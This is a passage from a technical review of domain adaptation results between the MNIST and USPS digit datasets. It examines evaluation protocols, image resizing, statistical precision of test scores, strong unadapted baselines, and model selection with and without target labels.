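The full protocol gives higher accuracies but smaller gains over the source-only model, because the extra data helps that model more than the adapted one. From MNIST to USPS, DIAL's accuracy rises by 2 points while its gain falls by almost half. From USPS to MNIST, its accuracy also rises, from 97.3% to 99.1%, while its gain falls from 36.7 to 31.6 points.

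The target-supervised model of Zhang and colleagues reaches 95.65% with 1,800 labelled USPS images and 96.71% with all 7,291. The share of the gap that DIAL covers hardly changes, from 97% under the sampled protocol to 103% under the full one. The same method can therefore look much weaker or slightly stronger on the larger sets, depending on whether a paper reports the gain or the share of the gap covered.

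The sampled source-only result for G2A, 75.2% ± 1.6, is identical to the one Tzeng and colleagues published, including the standard deviation. If Sankaranarayanan and colleagues copied it, the 17.6-point gain is the difference between models from two research groups.

Part of the lower baseline in the sampled protocol comes from having too few labelled training digits, rather than from the shift to USPS. Volpi and colleagues also tested their source classifier on MNIST's own test images, where it got 96.0% right with 2,000 training images and 99.2% with 50,000. The source error term in the bound on target error therefore fell from 4.0% to 0.8% while the two domains stayed the same.

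Adaptation can partly make up for a small training set. In the sampled protocol, the 1,800 unlabelled USPS images nearly double the number of digits available for training, while in the full protocol, the 7,291 USPS images add only 12%. Some of the gain on small samples may therefore come from having more digits of any kind. A control experiment could test this by replacing the USPS images with 1,800 extra unlabelled MNIST images and measuring how much of the gain remains.

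The protocol can also change which parts of a method seem to matter. LS-ADDA and DI differ mainly in whether the two domains share an encoder. They tie at 91.4% on the small samples, but DI leads by 4.2 points on the larger sets. A researcher who ran only the sampled protocol would have concluded that sharing an encoder makes no difference between MNIST and USPS.

These comparisons change the numbers of source and target images together, so they cannot show which matters more. Having few target images can by itself lower the score by several points, as in the experiments by Kim and colleagues with 10 target images per class instead of 100.

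To prevent overfitting on the small samples, Saito and colleagues stopped training between MNIST and USPS after 200 epochs of 13 steps each, or 2,600 updates, compared with 20,000 for their other digit pairs. Results also vary more between runs when each run draws its own sample. Zhang and colleagues report a standard deviation in source-only accuracy of 1.30 points under the sampled protocol and 0.47 under the full protocol.

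### Four scores for gradient reversal

Ganin and Lempitsky did not test gradient reversal on USPS, so later authors had no original result to quote. Four different versions of its MNIST to USPS score now appear in the literature.

- 77.1% ± 1.8 comes from Tzeng and colleagues, who used the sampled protocol and a small convolutional network, a modified LeNet. Their source-only model reached 75.2%, so the gain was 1.9 points.
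- 85.1% comes from Bousmalis and colleagues, who describe a split with 50,000 MNIST and 6,562 USPS images and used some target labels to choose settings. Their source-only model reached 78.9%, which makes the gain 6.2 points.
- 89.1% comes from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Similarity Learning* (2017), which uses all the labelled source images and all the unlabelled target images. Its table gives no source-only result.
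- 91.11% appears in the table of French and colleagues, who drew their gradient reversal results from two earlier papers. One is by Ganin and Lempitsky and has no USPS experiment. The figure must therefore come from the other, in which Ghifary and colleagues introduced DRCN, a network that learns to classify source images and reconstruct target images. French and colleagues do not give the sample sizes, network or augmentation behind it.

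The 89.1% in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Similarity Learning* is also an average of the accuracies for the ten digits, whereas most papers average over images. If a method's accuracy on eights rises by ten percentage points and nothing else changes, the average over digits rises by 1 point. The average over images rises by only 0.7 points if eights make up 7% of the test images, as they do of the USPS training images.

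Sample size probably explains part of the 14-point range, since the lowest score comes from the smallest sample, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The source-only scores from Tzeng and Bousmalis differ by less than 4 points, but their gradient reversal scores differ by 8, so the network, the training settings or how those settings were chosen must also matter.

Saito and colleagues handle the conflict sensibly by giving each protocol its own column, with 77.1% in one and 85.1% in the other. But their sampled column lists 91.3% for Domain Separation Networks, and Bousmalis and colleagues, who describe the larger split, report the same score in their table.

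According to Volpi and colleagues, that table mixes results from the two protocols. It lists PixelDA, the translation method that Bousmalis and colleagues propose, at 95.9% and CoGAN at 91.2%, an apparent lead of 4.7 points. But 91.2% is also CoGAN's score under the sampled protocol. Zhang and colleagues list CoGAN at 95.65% under the full protocol, which cuts the lead to a quarter of a point, or five test images.

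French and colleagues list ADDA's 89.4% in the same column as the 98.13% from their own method, self-ensembling. But ADDA trained on 2,000 labelled digits and self-ensembling trained on 60,000, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from the method.

Anyone who copies a score also assumes that the original was right. Bousmalis and colleagues tried to reproduce the 91.80% that Ghifary and colleagues reported for DRCN, first with the published code and then with their own implementation, but neither attempt came close.

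### What enlarging a USPS digit does

A network normally takes images of one fixed size, so researchers have to bring the 16×16 USPS images and the 28×28 MNIST images to a common size. French et al. and Volpi et al. enlarge USPS to 28×28. Sankaranarayanan et al. and Zhang et al. resize both sets to 32×32. Rozantsev, Salzmann and Fua shrink MNIST to 16×16.

Enlarging an image adds pixels but no detail. Enlarging a 16×16 USPS image to 28×28 raises the pixel count from 256 to 784, and bilinear interpolation fills in the extra values. This turns a sharp edge into a more gradual change from black to white. Across a vertical edge where a black pixel (0) sits next to a white one (1), the values can become 0, 0.21, 0.79 and 1 at 28×28, or 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 at 32×32. MNIST digits have grey edges too, but they have up to 20 pixels of real detail from top to bottom, while an enlarged USPS digit has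 at most 16 pixels of detail spread over 28.

Enlarging USPS images also widens the strokes. A stroke two pixels wide in the original becomes 3.5 pixels wide at 28×28 and four at 32×32. If stroke width is an eighth of digit height in both sets, strokes at 28×28 are 2.5 pixels wide in MNIST and 3.5 in the enlarged USPS images. The USPS strokes are then 40% thicker than those a network trained on MNIST has learned from, even if both writers used the same pen.

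The mismatch comes from the margin around MNIST digits, which USPS digits lack. Resizing the whole frame to any common format keeps the relative size of the digits the same. The table gives the greatest possible height of a digit, in pixels.

| Procedure | MNIST digit | USPS digit | USPS height ÷ MNIST height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge USPS to 28×28 | 20 | 28 | 1.4 |
| Resize both to 32×32 | 22.9 | 32 | 1.4 |
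| Shrink MNIST to 16×16 | 11.4 | 16 | 1.4 |
| Place USPS in a 28×28 frame without enlarging it | 20 | 16 | 0.8 |
| Enlarge USPS to 20×20 and place it in a 28×28 frame | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |

The last procedure would remove the difference in size without any labels or training. It would also let researchers centre USPS digits by centre of mass, as in MNIST, which places top-heavy digits lower than centring their bounding boxes would. For example, if the centre of mass of a 9 lies 8 pixels below the top of its 20-pixel box, MNIST's procedure places the box from row 6 to row 26, while centring the box itself would place it from row 4 to row 24.

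Shrinking MNIST images gives both datasets the same resolution but loses detail. An MNIST digit ends up about 11 pixels tall, and small features such as the gap that separates a 3 from an 8 may close up. Rozantsev, Salzmann and Fua also apply $L_2$ normalisation, which divides every pixel by the square root of the sum of squared pixel values in its image. If one image has twice as many white pixels as another, its white pixels end up 71% as bright. This narrows the difference in total brightness between thick and thin digits but doesn't change the width of their strokes.

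It is hard to tell from the published results how much accuracy depends on the way USPS images are resized. French and colleagues, Volpi and colleagues, and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues each use only one resizing method. With large training sets and no random shifts, source-only accuracy at 28×28 is 79.7% in Volpi and 82.0% in French. At 32×32 it is 79.1% in Sankaranarayanan and 86.3% in Zhang. Because results at the same size can differ by 7 points, comparing papers can't separate the effect of image size from other differences between the experiments.

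Some indirect evidence suggests that position and framing matter. The source-only model of French and colleagues improves a great deal when they randomly shift the training images by up to two pixels, which is about the displacement of the 9 in the example above. A direct test would need only one network, trained on unchanged MNIST images and scored on the same 2,007 USPS digits once for each way of fitting them into a 28×28 frame. If enlarging the digits to 20×20 raised the source-only score by several points, part of the reported adaptation gain would come from undoing a poor choice of frame.

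### How precise is a score from 2,007 images?

One USPS test image is worth 0.05 percentage points. The test set is also only a sample of all the digits that the Buffalo post office could have supplied, and another sample of the same size would have given a slightly different accuracy. For a true accuracy $p$ and $n$ independent test images, the typical size of this variation is the *standard error*:

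$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At an accuracy of $p = 0.98$ on $n = 2{,}007$ test images, the standard error is 0.31 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 97.4% to 98.6%. At 96% accuracy, the standard error is 0.44 points. Both standard errors are probably a little too small, because digits from the same zip code share a writer and a pen, so they are not independent if several are in the test set.

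This is large compared with the differences between many methods. Under the full protocol, published scores include 95.9% for PixelDA, 96.2% for DIFA, 96.4% for *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Similarity Learning* and 96.5% for MCD. The best and worst scores differ by about 12 images, which is roughly one standard error of the difference between two such scores, so the ranking could easily change on a different set of 2,007 digits.

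Suppose that method A scores 98.0% and method B scores 98.7%, which means 40 errors and 26 errors. If the two scores came from separate test sets, the standard error of their difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.98 \times 0.02 + 0.987 \times 0.013}{2007}} \approx 0.40 \text{ points}$$

If the methods were equally accurate, a difference of at least 0.7 points would turn up by chance about 8% of the time.

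But both methods classify the same images, and a damaged 5 is likely to defeat both. A *paired* test uses this information. It ignores the images on which both methods are right or both are wrong, and looks only at those on which one succeeds and the other fails. Suppose that 20 of the errors are shared:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 1,961 | 6 |
| A wrong | 20 | 20 |

On 26 images, one method is right and the other is wrong, and B is right on 20 of them. If the methods were equally good, each of the 26 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 would come up about 1% of the time. This comparison, called McNemar's test, gives much stronger evidence than the two accuracies alone because it leaves out the variation caused by images that are hard for both methods.

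The result depends on how many errors the two models share. If they share none, B is right on 40 images that A gets wrong and wrong on 26 that A gets right. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time. Accuracy tables don't include the number of shared errors, so readers can't run the test from them. Publishing each model's 2,007 predictions would make the test possible, and the file would be very small.

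Even a paired test compares two trained networks, and the same method produces a slightly different network on each run because the random seed sets the starting weights, the order of the images and the augmentation. In French and colleagues' results on USPS, the standard deviation over five runs ranges from 0.11 points for self-ensembling with random shifts to 1.16 points for the source-only model without them. MCD varies even more in its least stable setting under the full protocol, where it scores 93.1% ± 1.9.

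Repeating the training reduces the uncertainty from the choice of seeds, but not the uncertainty from the choice of test images. French and colleagues report 98.13% ± 0.17 over five runs, so the standard error from the choice of seeds is $0.17/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.08$ points. But all five runs use the same 2,007 test images, so the error from sampling those images stays at about 0.3 points. The "± 0.17" in the table therefore makes the result look more precise than it is. For example, the adapted model's lead of about ten images over the target-supervised one is about one standard error if the two scores are treated as independent.

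To account for uncertainty from both the test images and the random seeds, researchers could run each method several times and record the share of runs that classify each test image correctly. They could then take the difference between the two methods' shares for each image and compute its mean and standard error over the 2,007 images. They could use the spread between runs to estimate the remaining uncertainty from the seeds.

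The number after a "±" sometimes describes variation within a training run rather than across repeated runs. For MNIST to USPS, Volpi and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation over the last stages of training. They argue that picking a single moment would be arbitrary because accuracy keeps oscillating in adversarial training. This is a reasonable way to report a noisy training curve, but it doesn't measure how much the result would change with another seed. Zhang and colleagues copy their DI result into a table as 91.4 ± 0.0, next to Zhang and colleagues' own 95.02 ± 0.22 from repeated runs with new starting weights, so a reader could easily conclude that DI gives the same accuracy on every run.

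### Unreadable digits and wrong labels

People cannot read some of the digits in USPS, so no method should be expected to reach 100% on it. The self-ensembling model of French and colleagues gets only about 38 of the 2,007 test images wrong.

Further improvement at that level is hard to interpret. If people cannot read a digit, a network that outputs the stored label may have found a real trace of the missing stroke, or it may have guessed. A network trained on USPS labels can also learn patterns in how the dataset is labeled, such as which label a 5 usually has after it loses its top stroke. An adapted network has no USPS labels to learn these patterns from, so it is less likely to match the stored labels on these images.

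The wrong labels that Le Cun and colleagues found also distort the score, because a network is marked wrong when it reads those digits correctly. Suppose 20 of the 2,007 labels are wrong. A network that read every digit correctly would score 99.0%, and more than half of the errors of a model at 98.13% could be correct readings. If method A reads some of these 20 digits correctly and method B makes the same mistakes as the labels, B scores higher on those digits.

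Checking this takes little work when two methods are close. In the example with 40 and 26 errors, only 26 images separate A from B. One person could look through them in a few minutes and count how many are legible and correctly labeled.

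## How much gain is left over a strong unadapted model?

Adaptation from MNIST to USPS improves a strong unadapted model's accuracy by about two percentage points or less. French and colleagues measured a gain of two points over a source-only model trained on shifted and distorted copies of the MNIST digits, and Murez and colleagues found almost no gain with a larger network. Published gains of 15 or 20 points on this pair are measured against much weaker source-only models. Adaptation adds more from USPS to MNIST, and more again from SVHN to MNIST.

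### Shifting and distorting the training digits

French and colleagues trained all their models at three levels of augmentation. The lowest level adds random noise to the pixels, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The middle level also shifts each image by up to two pixels. The highest level adds a random affine transformation, which multiplies the pixel coordinates by

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1+a & b \\ c & 1+d \end{bmatrix}$$

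where $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. A value of 0.1 for $a$ changes the width of the digit by about 10%, and a value of 0.1 for $b$ makes a 20-pixel vertical stroke lean by two pixels.

The table gives mean accuracies over five runs, in per cent, and gains in percentage points.

| Direction | Augmentation | Source-only | Adapted | Target-supervised | Gain |
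|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | Noise | 82.03 | 88.14 | 97.29 | 6.11 |
| MNIST to USPS | Noise, shifts | 95.39 | 98.13 | 97.65 | 2.74 |
| MNIST to USPS | Noise, shifts, affine | 96.25 | 98.23 | 97.83 | 1.98 |
| USPS to MNIST | Noise | 77.55 | 92.35 | 99.53 | 14.80 |
| USPS to MNIST | Noise, shifts | 77.53 | 97.28 | 99.62 | 19.75 |
| USPS to MNIST | Noise, shifts, affine | 91.97 | 99.54 | 99.62 | 7.57 |

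From MNIST to USPS, the two-pixel shifts raise the source-only model's accuracy by 13 points, more than twice what self-ensembling adds to the model trained with noise alone. An unadapted network trained on shifted digits beats an adapted one trained without shifts by 7 points. The unadapted network scores higher than every earlier adaptation method that French and colleagues list, the best of which reached 95.04%. However, some of those methods used smaller training samples and different networks.

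The remaining gain of two percentage points is probably real. It amounts to about 40 test images, and its standard error, based on the variation between runs, is only 0.25 points.

These gains also look larger as a share of the errors. With affine distortions, adaptation cuts the number of misread USPS digits from about 75 to 36, or 53%. With noise alone, it removes only 34% of the errors, even though the gain in percentage points is three times as large. The largest possible gain in points shrinks as the baseline approaches 100%, so a small gain is weak evidence that a method does little.

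More of the gain remains from USPS to MNIST. Even compared with the best source-only model, adaptation corrects 757 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, or 94% of that model's errors. The results with less augmentation vary too much between runs to rank. The adapted model trained with only noise augmentation has a standard deviation of 8.61 points over five runs, so the rise in the gain from 14.80 to 19.75 points could be due to chance.

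Shifting the training images doesn't improve the source-only model from USPS to MNIST, while affine distortions add 14 points. The difference may come from how much of the image each digit fills. An enlarged USPS digit fills its image, and an affine transformation can shrink it towards the size of an MNIST digit, but a shift can't. In the opposite direction, shifts move MNIST strokes into the margin, where USPS digits also have strokes.

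The larger gain may also come partly from having more images, since the unlabelled MNIST images give the adapted model nine times as many training digits as the source-only model has.

The same distortions help much less when the domains differ in colour and background. From synthetic digits to SVHN, source-only accuracy stays near 87% at all three augmentation levels, and adaptation still adds 10 points at the highest level. From SVHN to MNIST, augmentation raises source-only accuracy from 66.5% to 71.7%, and adding adaptation raises it to 99.3%.

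### What does the target-supervised score limit?

The best adapted models in the table beat the target-supervised model on USPS, which has far fewer labelled digits to learn from. With affine distortions, the margin is only 0.40 points, or eight images, and could easily disappear on another test set.

The same paper has a clearer example in object recognition. French and colleagues train on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and test on STL, a similar set with only 5,000 training images. With shifts and horizontal flips, the source-only model reaches 75.2% and the target-supervised model 71.0%, so the unadapted model exceeds the supposed maximum. From USPS to MNIST, where the supervised model has 60,000 target labels, the adapted model scores just below the supervised one.

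The target-supervised score measures how well a particular network performs when trained on a particular number of target labels. A model trained on labelled MNIST and labelled USPS together would be a more demanding reference, since it would have all the adapted model's training data plus the USPS labels. French and colleagues do not include such a model in their table.

The training method also differs. French and colleagues take their STL result as further evidence that self-ensembling is a good *regulariser*, meaning that it reduces overfitting. Requiring consistent answers for altered copies of an image could improve a classifier even if source and target were the same. Adding the consistency loss to the target-supervised model would show how much of its deficit comes from lacking this regularisation. Adding the loss to the source-only model, using only MNIST images, would show how much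 of the adaptation gain comes from regularisation.

### A larger network

Murez and colleagues ran their translation method with two encoders, a small LeNet and a DenseNet, a deeper network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. With the DenseNet, they report these accuracies in per cent:

| Direction | Source-only | Adapted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 95.0 | 95.1 | 0.1 |
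| USPS to MNIST | 88.1 | 92.2 | 4.1 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 80.1 | 92.1 | 12.0 |

Adaptation from MNIST to USPS yields only two more correctly classified images. The method can achieve larger gains, since it adds 12 points from SVHN to MNIST with the same encoder. Murez and colleagues note that the DenseNet without adaptation beats almost all earlier adaptation methods. It also beats their own adapted LeNet, which scores 92.1% from MNIST to USPS.

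With the LeNet, the gain from MNIST to USPS appears to be 16.9 points over the source-only model, which the table lists at 75.2%. That baseline is unlikely to come from the same experiment as the adapted result. All three LeNet source-only results (75.2%, 57.1% and 60.1%) are identical to those Tzeng and colleagues had published. Tzeng and colleagues trained on 2,000 MNIST images, while Murez and colleagues describe the full training sets and mention no sampling. The networks differ too, since Murez and colleagues use four convolutional layers with batch normalisation, and Tzeng and colleagues took their LeNet from the example code of Caffe, a deep-learning library.

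The 16.9-point gain may therefore combine the effects of adaptation, thirty times more labelled data and a different network. One run of the new LeNet trained only on MNIST would have shown how much of the gain came from adaptation. The DenseNet comparison is more reliable, though Murez and colleagues don't report how much its results vary between runs.

### Source-only scores from 43% to 96%

Other groups have published much weaker baselines for the same pair. In *An In-Depth Analysis of Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation for Digit Classification*, Choi, Rodriguez and Young (2024) reimplemented ADDA and tested it in all six directions between MNIST, USPS and SVHN. Their largest gain was 25.8 points, from MNIST to USPS, where ADDA raised accuracy from the source-only model's 43.1% to 68.9%. But the adapted model was still 13 points less accurate than the weakest source-only model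 of French and colleagues.

Choi and colleagues expected the large gain because MNIST and USPS are so similar, but that similarity should also have produced a high score before adaptation. Without adaptation, their model trained on SVHN's house numbers classifies 59.7% of USPS digits correctly, well above the model trained on MNIST, although house numbers look far less like USPS digits. The MNIST model scores 98.8% on MNIST, so it learned its own domain well. Some detail of image preparation, such as the range of pixel values, may have made the shift unnecessarily hard.

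The documentation of pytorch-ada, a software library of adaptation methods, shows nearly the opposite result. Its source-only model reaches 94.2% ± 1.07 from MNIST to USPS over five runs. All methods use the same network, number of epochs and batch size, and only one of six beats the baseline:

- DAN, which reduces a statistical distance between source and target features, scores 95.0% ± 0.83.
- Gradient reversal scores 93.8% ± 1.06.
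- CDAN, which also gives the domain classifier the predicted classes, scores 90.7%, and a variant that puts less weight on uncertain predictions scores 90.3%.
- JAN, which matches the joint distribution of several layers, scores 89.5%.
- WDGRL, which minimises another distance between the feature distributions, scores 85.7%.

DAN's lead of 0.8 points has a standard error of about 0.6 from variation between runs alone, so it may be due to chance. CDAN and JAN lose too much accuracy for chance to explain. These results use default settings, and careful tuning would probably raise some of them. But CDAN's code does work on harder pairs, where it raises accuracy from 60.2% to 79.0% on SVHN to MNIST and from 34.0% to 68.4% on MNIST to MNIST-M.

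The next table compares the MNIST to USPS results. It shows each group's own method, except for pytorch-ada, where it shows the best of the six methods.

| Source | Source-only | Adapted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 43.1 | 68.9 | 25.8 |
| Kim and colleagues | 63.4 | 95.6 | 32.2 |
| Tzeng and colleagues | 75.2 | 89.4 | 14.2 |
| pytorch-ada | 94.2 | 95.0 | 0.8 |
| Murez and colleagues, DenseNet | 95.0 | 95.1 | 0.1 |
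| French and colleagues, affine | 96.3 | 98.2 | 2.0 |

Kim and colleagues (2026) report the largest gain, 32.2 points, but their adapted model is still slightly less accurate than the unadapted model French and colleagues published in 2018. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Kim and colleagues study how methods cope with few target images and allow only 1,000, all unlabelled. However, a source-only model needs no target images, so this limit does not explain why theirs has an accuracy of only 63.4%.

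### Do gains shrink with newer backbones?

The DenseNet result covers only one method on one dataset pair. In *UDA-Bench*, Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024) tested the same idea on larger images, with many adaptation methods in a common framework. They first ran the published code of several methods on source data alone, with every adaptation loss switched off. The accuracies should have matched, but they varied considerably. For example, one codebase averaged predictions over ten crops of each test image, and another used stronger augmentation on source images.

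They then compared ResNet-50, the usual backbone in this research, with four newer ones of similar size. All five had first been trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. One of the newer ones is Swin, a *vision transformer*, which splits an image into patches and learns which patches to combine.

Kalluri and colleagues report the best method's gain as a percentage of source-only accuracy. The last two columns below convert it into percentage points and into the share of source-only errors that adaptation removes.

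| Shift | Backbone | Source-only accuracy | Relative gain | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs to clip art | ResNet-50 | 44.9% | 20% | 9.0 | 16% |
| Photographs to clip art | Swin | 55.5% | 7% | 3.9 | 9% |
| Artworks to product photographs | ResNet-50 | 53.3% | 18% | 9.6 | 21% |
| Artworks to product photographs | Swin | 72.6% | 8% | 5.8 | 21% |

Adaptation from photographs to clip art helps less with Swin by every measure, and the unadapted Swin model beats the best published ResNet-50 method, which reaches 54.5%. Adaptation from artworks to product photographs gains fewer percentage points with Swin but still removes about a fifth of the errors. The gain there may be smaller simply because there are fewer errors left to remove.

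The best method also depends on the backbone. CDAN, a 2018 method, performs best at adapting from photographs to clip art with Swin and two of the other new backbones. PMTrans, a recent method designed for transformers, performs worse than CDAN when both use the same backbone. Kalluri and colleagues kept the settings from the original papers, most of which used ResNet-50, so some methods might recover part of their lost gain with new settings.

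Better pretraining, like a better backbone, can reduce the gain from adaptation. For a shift from photographs of birds to drawings, Kalluri and colleagues pretrained on a million images from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, instead of ImageNet. Accuracy without adaptation rose from 50.2% to 58.8%. The gain from the adaptation method ToAlign fell from 12.6 to 8.7 points, though combining the two gave the best result, 67.5%. For photographs of places in the United States and Asia, all four adaptation methods in this comparison scored below the unadapted model, whichever pretraining set they used.

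In adaptation from photographs to clip art, doubling the labelled source data raised accuracy by about 9% on average, while doubling the unlabelled target data raised it by less than 0.5%. If the same pattern holds for digits, the 60,000 MNIST labels account for most of the increase in scores under the full protocol.

*Trust-Aware Joint Feature-Prediction Discrepancy for Robust Domain Adaptation* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) plots a network's features before and after adaptation from USPS to synthetic digits. Without adaptation, the two domains form clearly separate clusters, and the paper's method brings them closer together. Such a plot cannot replace the accuracy score of a model trained only on the source domain, because a classifier can label digits correctly in both domains even when their features form separate clusters.

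Vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from images paired with captions, might classify the digits in both MNIST and USPS without training on either. The survey *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025) compares ways of adapting these models on three collections of everyday objects (Office-Home, VisDA and DomainNet) but not on digits. It is an open question how much adaptation would improve such a model on USPS.

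### Is augmentation already a form of adaptation?

A developer of adaptation methods could object that the strong baselines are not really unadapted. Choosing an augmentation means choosing which differences between images the network should ignore. If these are the differences between MNIST and USPS, the person who chose the augmentation has done part of the adaptation by hand.

The objection clearly applies to one experiment by French and colleagues. From MNIST to SVHN, they set the range of random brightness and contrast changes to match SVHN's images, and source-only accuracy rose from 28.7% to 62.0%. They had to look at target images to choose that range, and adaptation algorithms also use target images.

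The argument is less convincing for the two-pixel shifts. French and colleagues took these from Laine and Aila's earlier work on learning with few labels, which used SVHN and CIFAR-10. Anyone who knows that a slightly shifted 7 is still a 7 could choose them without seeing a USPS digit. Choosing affine distortions takes a little more judgement, since they helped with digits and traffic signs but lowered accuracy when adapting from STL to CIFAR-10.

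Even if augmentation counts as adaptation, a user still has to decide whether to run an adaptation algorithm as well. Random shifts take a few lines of code, so the useful figure is how much accuracy the algorithm adds to a model already trained with them.

A method could still be valuable if it learned from unlabelled images what a person would otherwise have to guess. French and colleagues' results allow a rough test of this, by comparing the source-only model with all the distortions against self-ensembling with noise alone. From MNIST to USPS, the distortions give 96.3% accuracy and self-ensembling 88.1%. From USPS to MNIST, the two are almost level, at 92.0% and 92.4%. From SVHN to MNIST, the distortions give only 71.7% and self-ensembling 93.3%, so in that case the unlabelled images supply something that shifting and stretching the source digits does not.

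## Were the models chosen with labels they should not have had?

Most published code for unsupervised domain adaptation chooses the final model by its accuracy on target labels, which a real user does not have. When researchers have chosen models without those labels, the loss in accuracy has ranged from a tenth of a point to more than 80 points. The loss depends on the data, how many models they choose from, and the score they use in place of accuracy.

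Every adaptation method requires such choices. Gradient reversal, for example, needs a learning rate, a weight for the domain loss, and a layer whose features go to the domain classifier. Researchers also have to decide when to stop training, which means choosing a *checkpoint*, a copy of the network saved during training. In supervised learning, they hold back some labelled images and keep the checkpoint that classifies the most of them correctly. Unsupervised adaptation has no labelled target images to hold back, and accuracy on the source can be misleading. The network of Choi and colleagues classified almost all of MNIST correctly but less than half of USPS.

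In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021) show how much the settings matter on digits. They used gradient reversal to adapt from MNIST to MNIST-M, trying 100 random settings at each of two layers and using target labels to choose the best. The best accuracy was 69.1% with the domain classifier attached to the class probabilities and 93.8% with it attached to the other layer. Ganin and Lempitsky originally reported 81.5%, starting from almost the same source-only accuracy.

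### Picking the best of twenty checkpoints

Choosing by target labels, or *oracle validation*, can produce a gain even when adaptation does nothing. Suppose a training run from MNIST to USPS saves 20 checkpoints with an average accuracy of 94%. Their true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, because training oscillates. Measuring each one on 2,007 test images adds a random error of about 0.53 points. If the two sources of variation are independent, the measured scores have a standard deviation of

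$$\sqrt{1.5^2 + 0.53^2} \approx 1.59 \text{ points}$$

The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best checkpoint will score about $94 + 1.87 \times 1.59 \approx 97.0\%$.

About 0.3 of those three extra points come from luck with the test images and would disappear on new digits. The other 2.6 or so would remain, because the chosen checkpoint does classify digits more accurately than its neighbours. But a user without labels can't tell which checkpoint is best, and one picked at random averages 94% accuracy.

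If the source-only model also has a true accuracy of 94%, and the researchers train and test it once, they will report an adaptation gain of three points. That is more than the two points French and colleagues measured over their best baseline. With 100 checkpoints, the apparent gain would be four points. Real checkpoints from one run share many of their errors, so choosing among 20 of them inflates the gain less than choosing among 20 independent draws.

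### What the papers state and what the code does

Musgrave and colleagues looked at 49 adaptation papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2021. They found official code for 35 of them and checked how it selected models.

| Basis for choosing models in the code | Papers |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on all target labels | 30 |
| Accuracy on a subset of target labels | 2 |
| Target accuracy combined with a consistency score | 1 |
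| Source accuracy | 1 |
| Confidence of predictions on the target | 1 |

33 of the 35 used target labels in some way. Only 11 papers named their *validator*, the score used to choose among models, and the code matched the paper in only two cases. Both papers had openly chosen models with a subset of the target labels. Six other papers named a more elaborate label-free validator, but the code for five of them used the oracle and the code for the sixth used prediction confidence.

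Released code may differ from the code behind a published table, so a mismatch with the paper does not prove that anyone misreported a result. But it means readers should assume oracle validation unless there is good evidence against it.

Several of the digit papers are unclear on this point. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) notes that the papers on ADDA, MCD and similarity learning describe their settings as fixed across experiments on the same dataset, but it is unclear how the researchers chose those settings. You, Wang and colleagues suspect that the researchers tuned them on one source-target pair using target labels and then reused them on the others.

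Researchers still use target labels to choose models. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) compares a model chosen without labels against published methods, all of which report their best accuracy as measured with target labels. Some recent work avoids this, such as *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026), which uses two label-free validators.

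### Label-free validators and how they fail

*Reverse validation* runs the adaptation twice. The adapted model first labels the target images. A second model then trains on those predicted labels and adapts back to the source, where its accuracy can be checked against the true labels. This doubles the training time and only compares whole training runs, so choosing a checkpoint within a run requires another validation method. It may also miss consistent swaps between classes. If the first model swaps 3s and 8s when labeling USPS, and the second aligns USPS 3s with MNIST 8s and USPS 8s with MNIST 3s, the errors cancel and the score on MNIST can still be perfect. Cycle consistency has the same weakness.

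*Importance-weighted validation* estimates the target error from labelled source images, giving more weight to those that are common in the target. The weight of an image is $w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)$. Under covariate shift, the weighted average of the source loss $\ell$ equals the target loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim S}\left[w(x)\,\ell(x)\right] = \sum_x p_S(x)\,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\ell(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim T}\left[\ell(x)\right]$$

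Suppose thick strokes occur in 10% of source digits and 60% of target digits, and the classifier misreads 8% of thick digits and 1% of thin ones. Its source error is 1.7%. Weighting thick digits by $0.6/0.1 = 6$ and thin ones by $0.4/0.9 \approx 0.44$ gives $0.1 \times 6 \times 8\% + 0.9 \times 0.44 \times 1\% \approx 5.2\%$, the correct target error.

The method fails if the target contains images that never occur in the source, because no source image can represent them. Even when the domains overlap, a few source images may have such large weights that the estimate depends almost entirely on them. This is a serious problem for raw pixels, because MNIST digits have a margin around them and so hardly any look like an enlarged USPS digit.

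*Deep embedded validation* (DEV), which You and colleagues introduced, computes the weights from the network's features, where adaptation has already brought the domains closer. A domain classifier gives the probability $M$ that a feature vector came from the source, and the weight is $\frac{n_S}{n_T}\cdot\frac{1-M}{M}$, where $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of source and target images used to train it. DEV then corrects for chance. The true weights average exactly 1, so if the weights in a sample average 1.2, the sample probably overstates the loss. With $L$ for the weighted losses and $W$ for the weights, the estimate is

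$$\text{DEV} = \overline{L} + \eta\,(\overline{W} - 1), \qquad \eta = -\frac{\text{Cov}(L, W)}{\text{Var}(W)}$$

If $\overline{L} = 0.06$, $\overline{W} = 1.2$ and $\eta = -0.05$, the corrected estimate is 0.05. Dividing by $\text{Var}(W)$ makes the score unstable when the weights are nearly equal, which happens when the features match well. Musgrave and colleagues found some extremely large scores in practice.

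DEV also assumes that a feature vector has the same label in both domains. In the example by Zhao and colleagues, the features match but the classes are reversed. The weighted source error is then zero whatever the weights, so DEV would give a perfect score to a model that is always wrong on the target.

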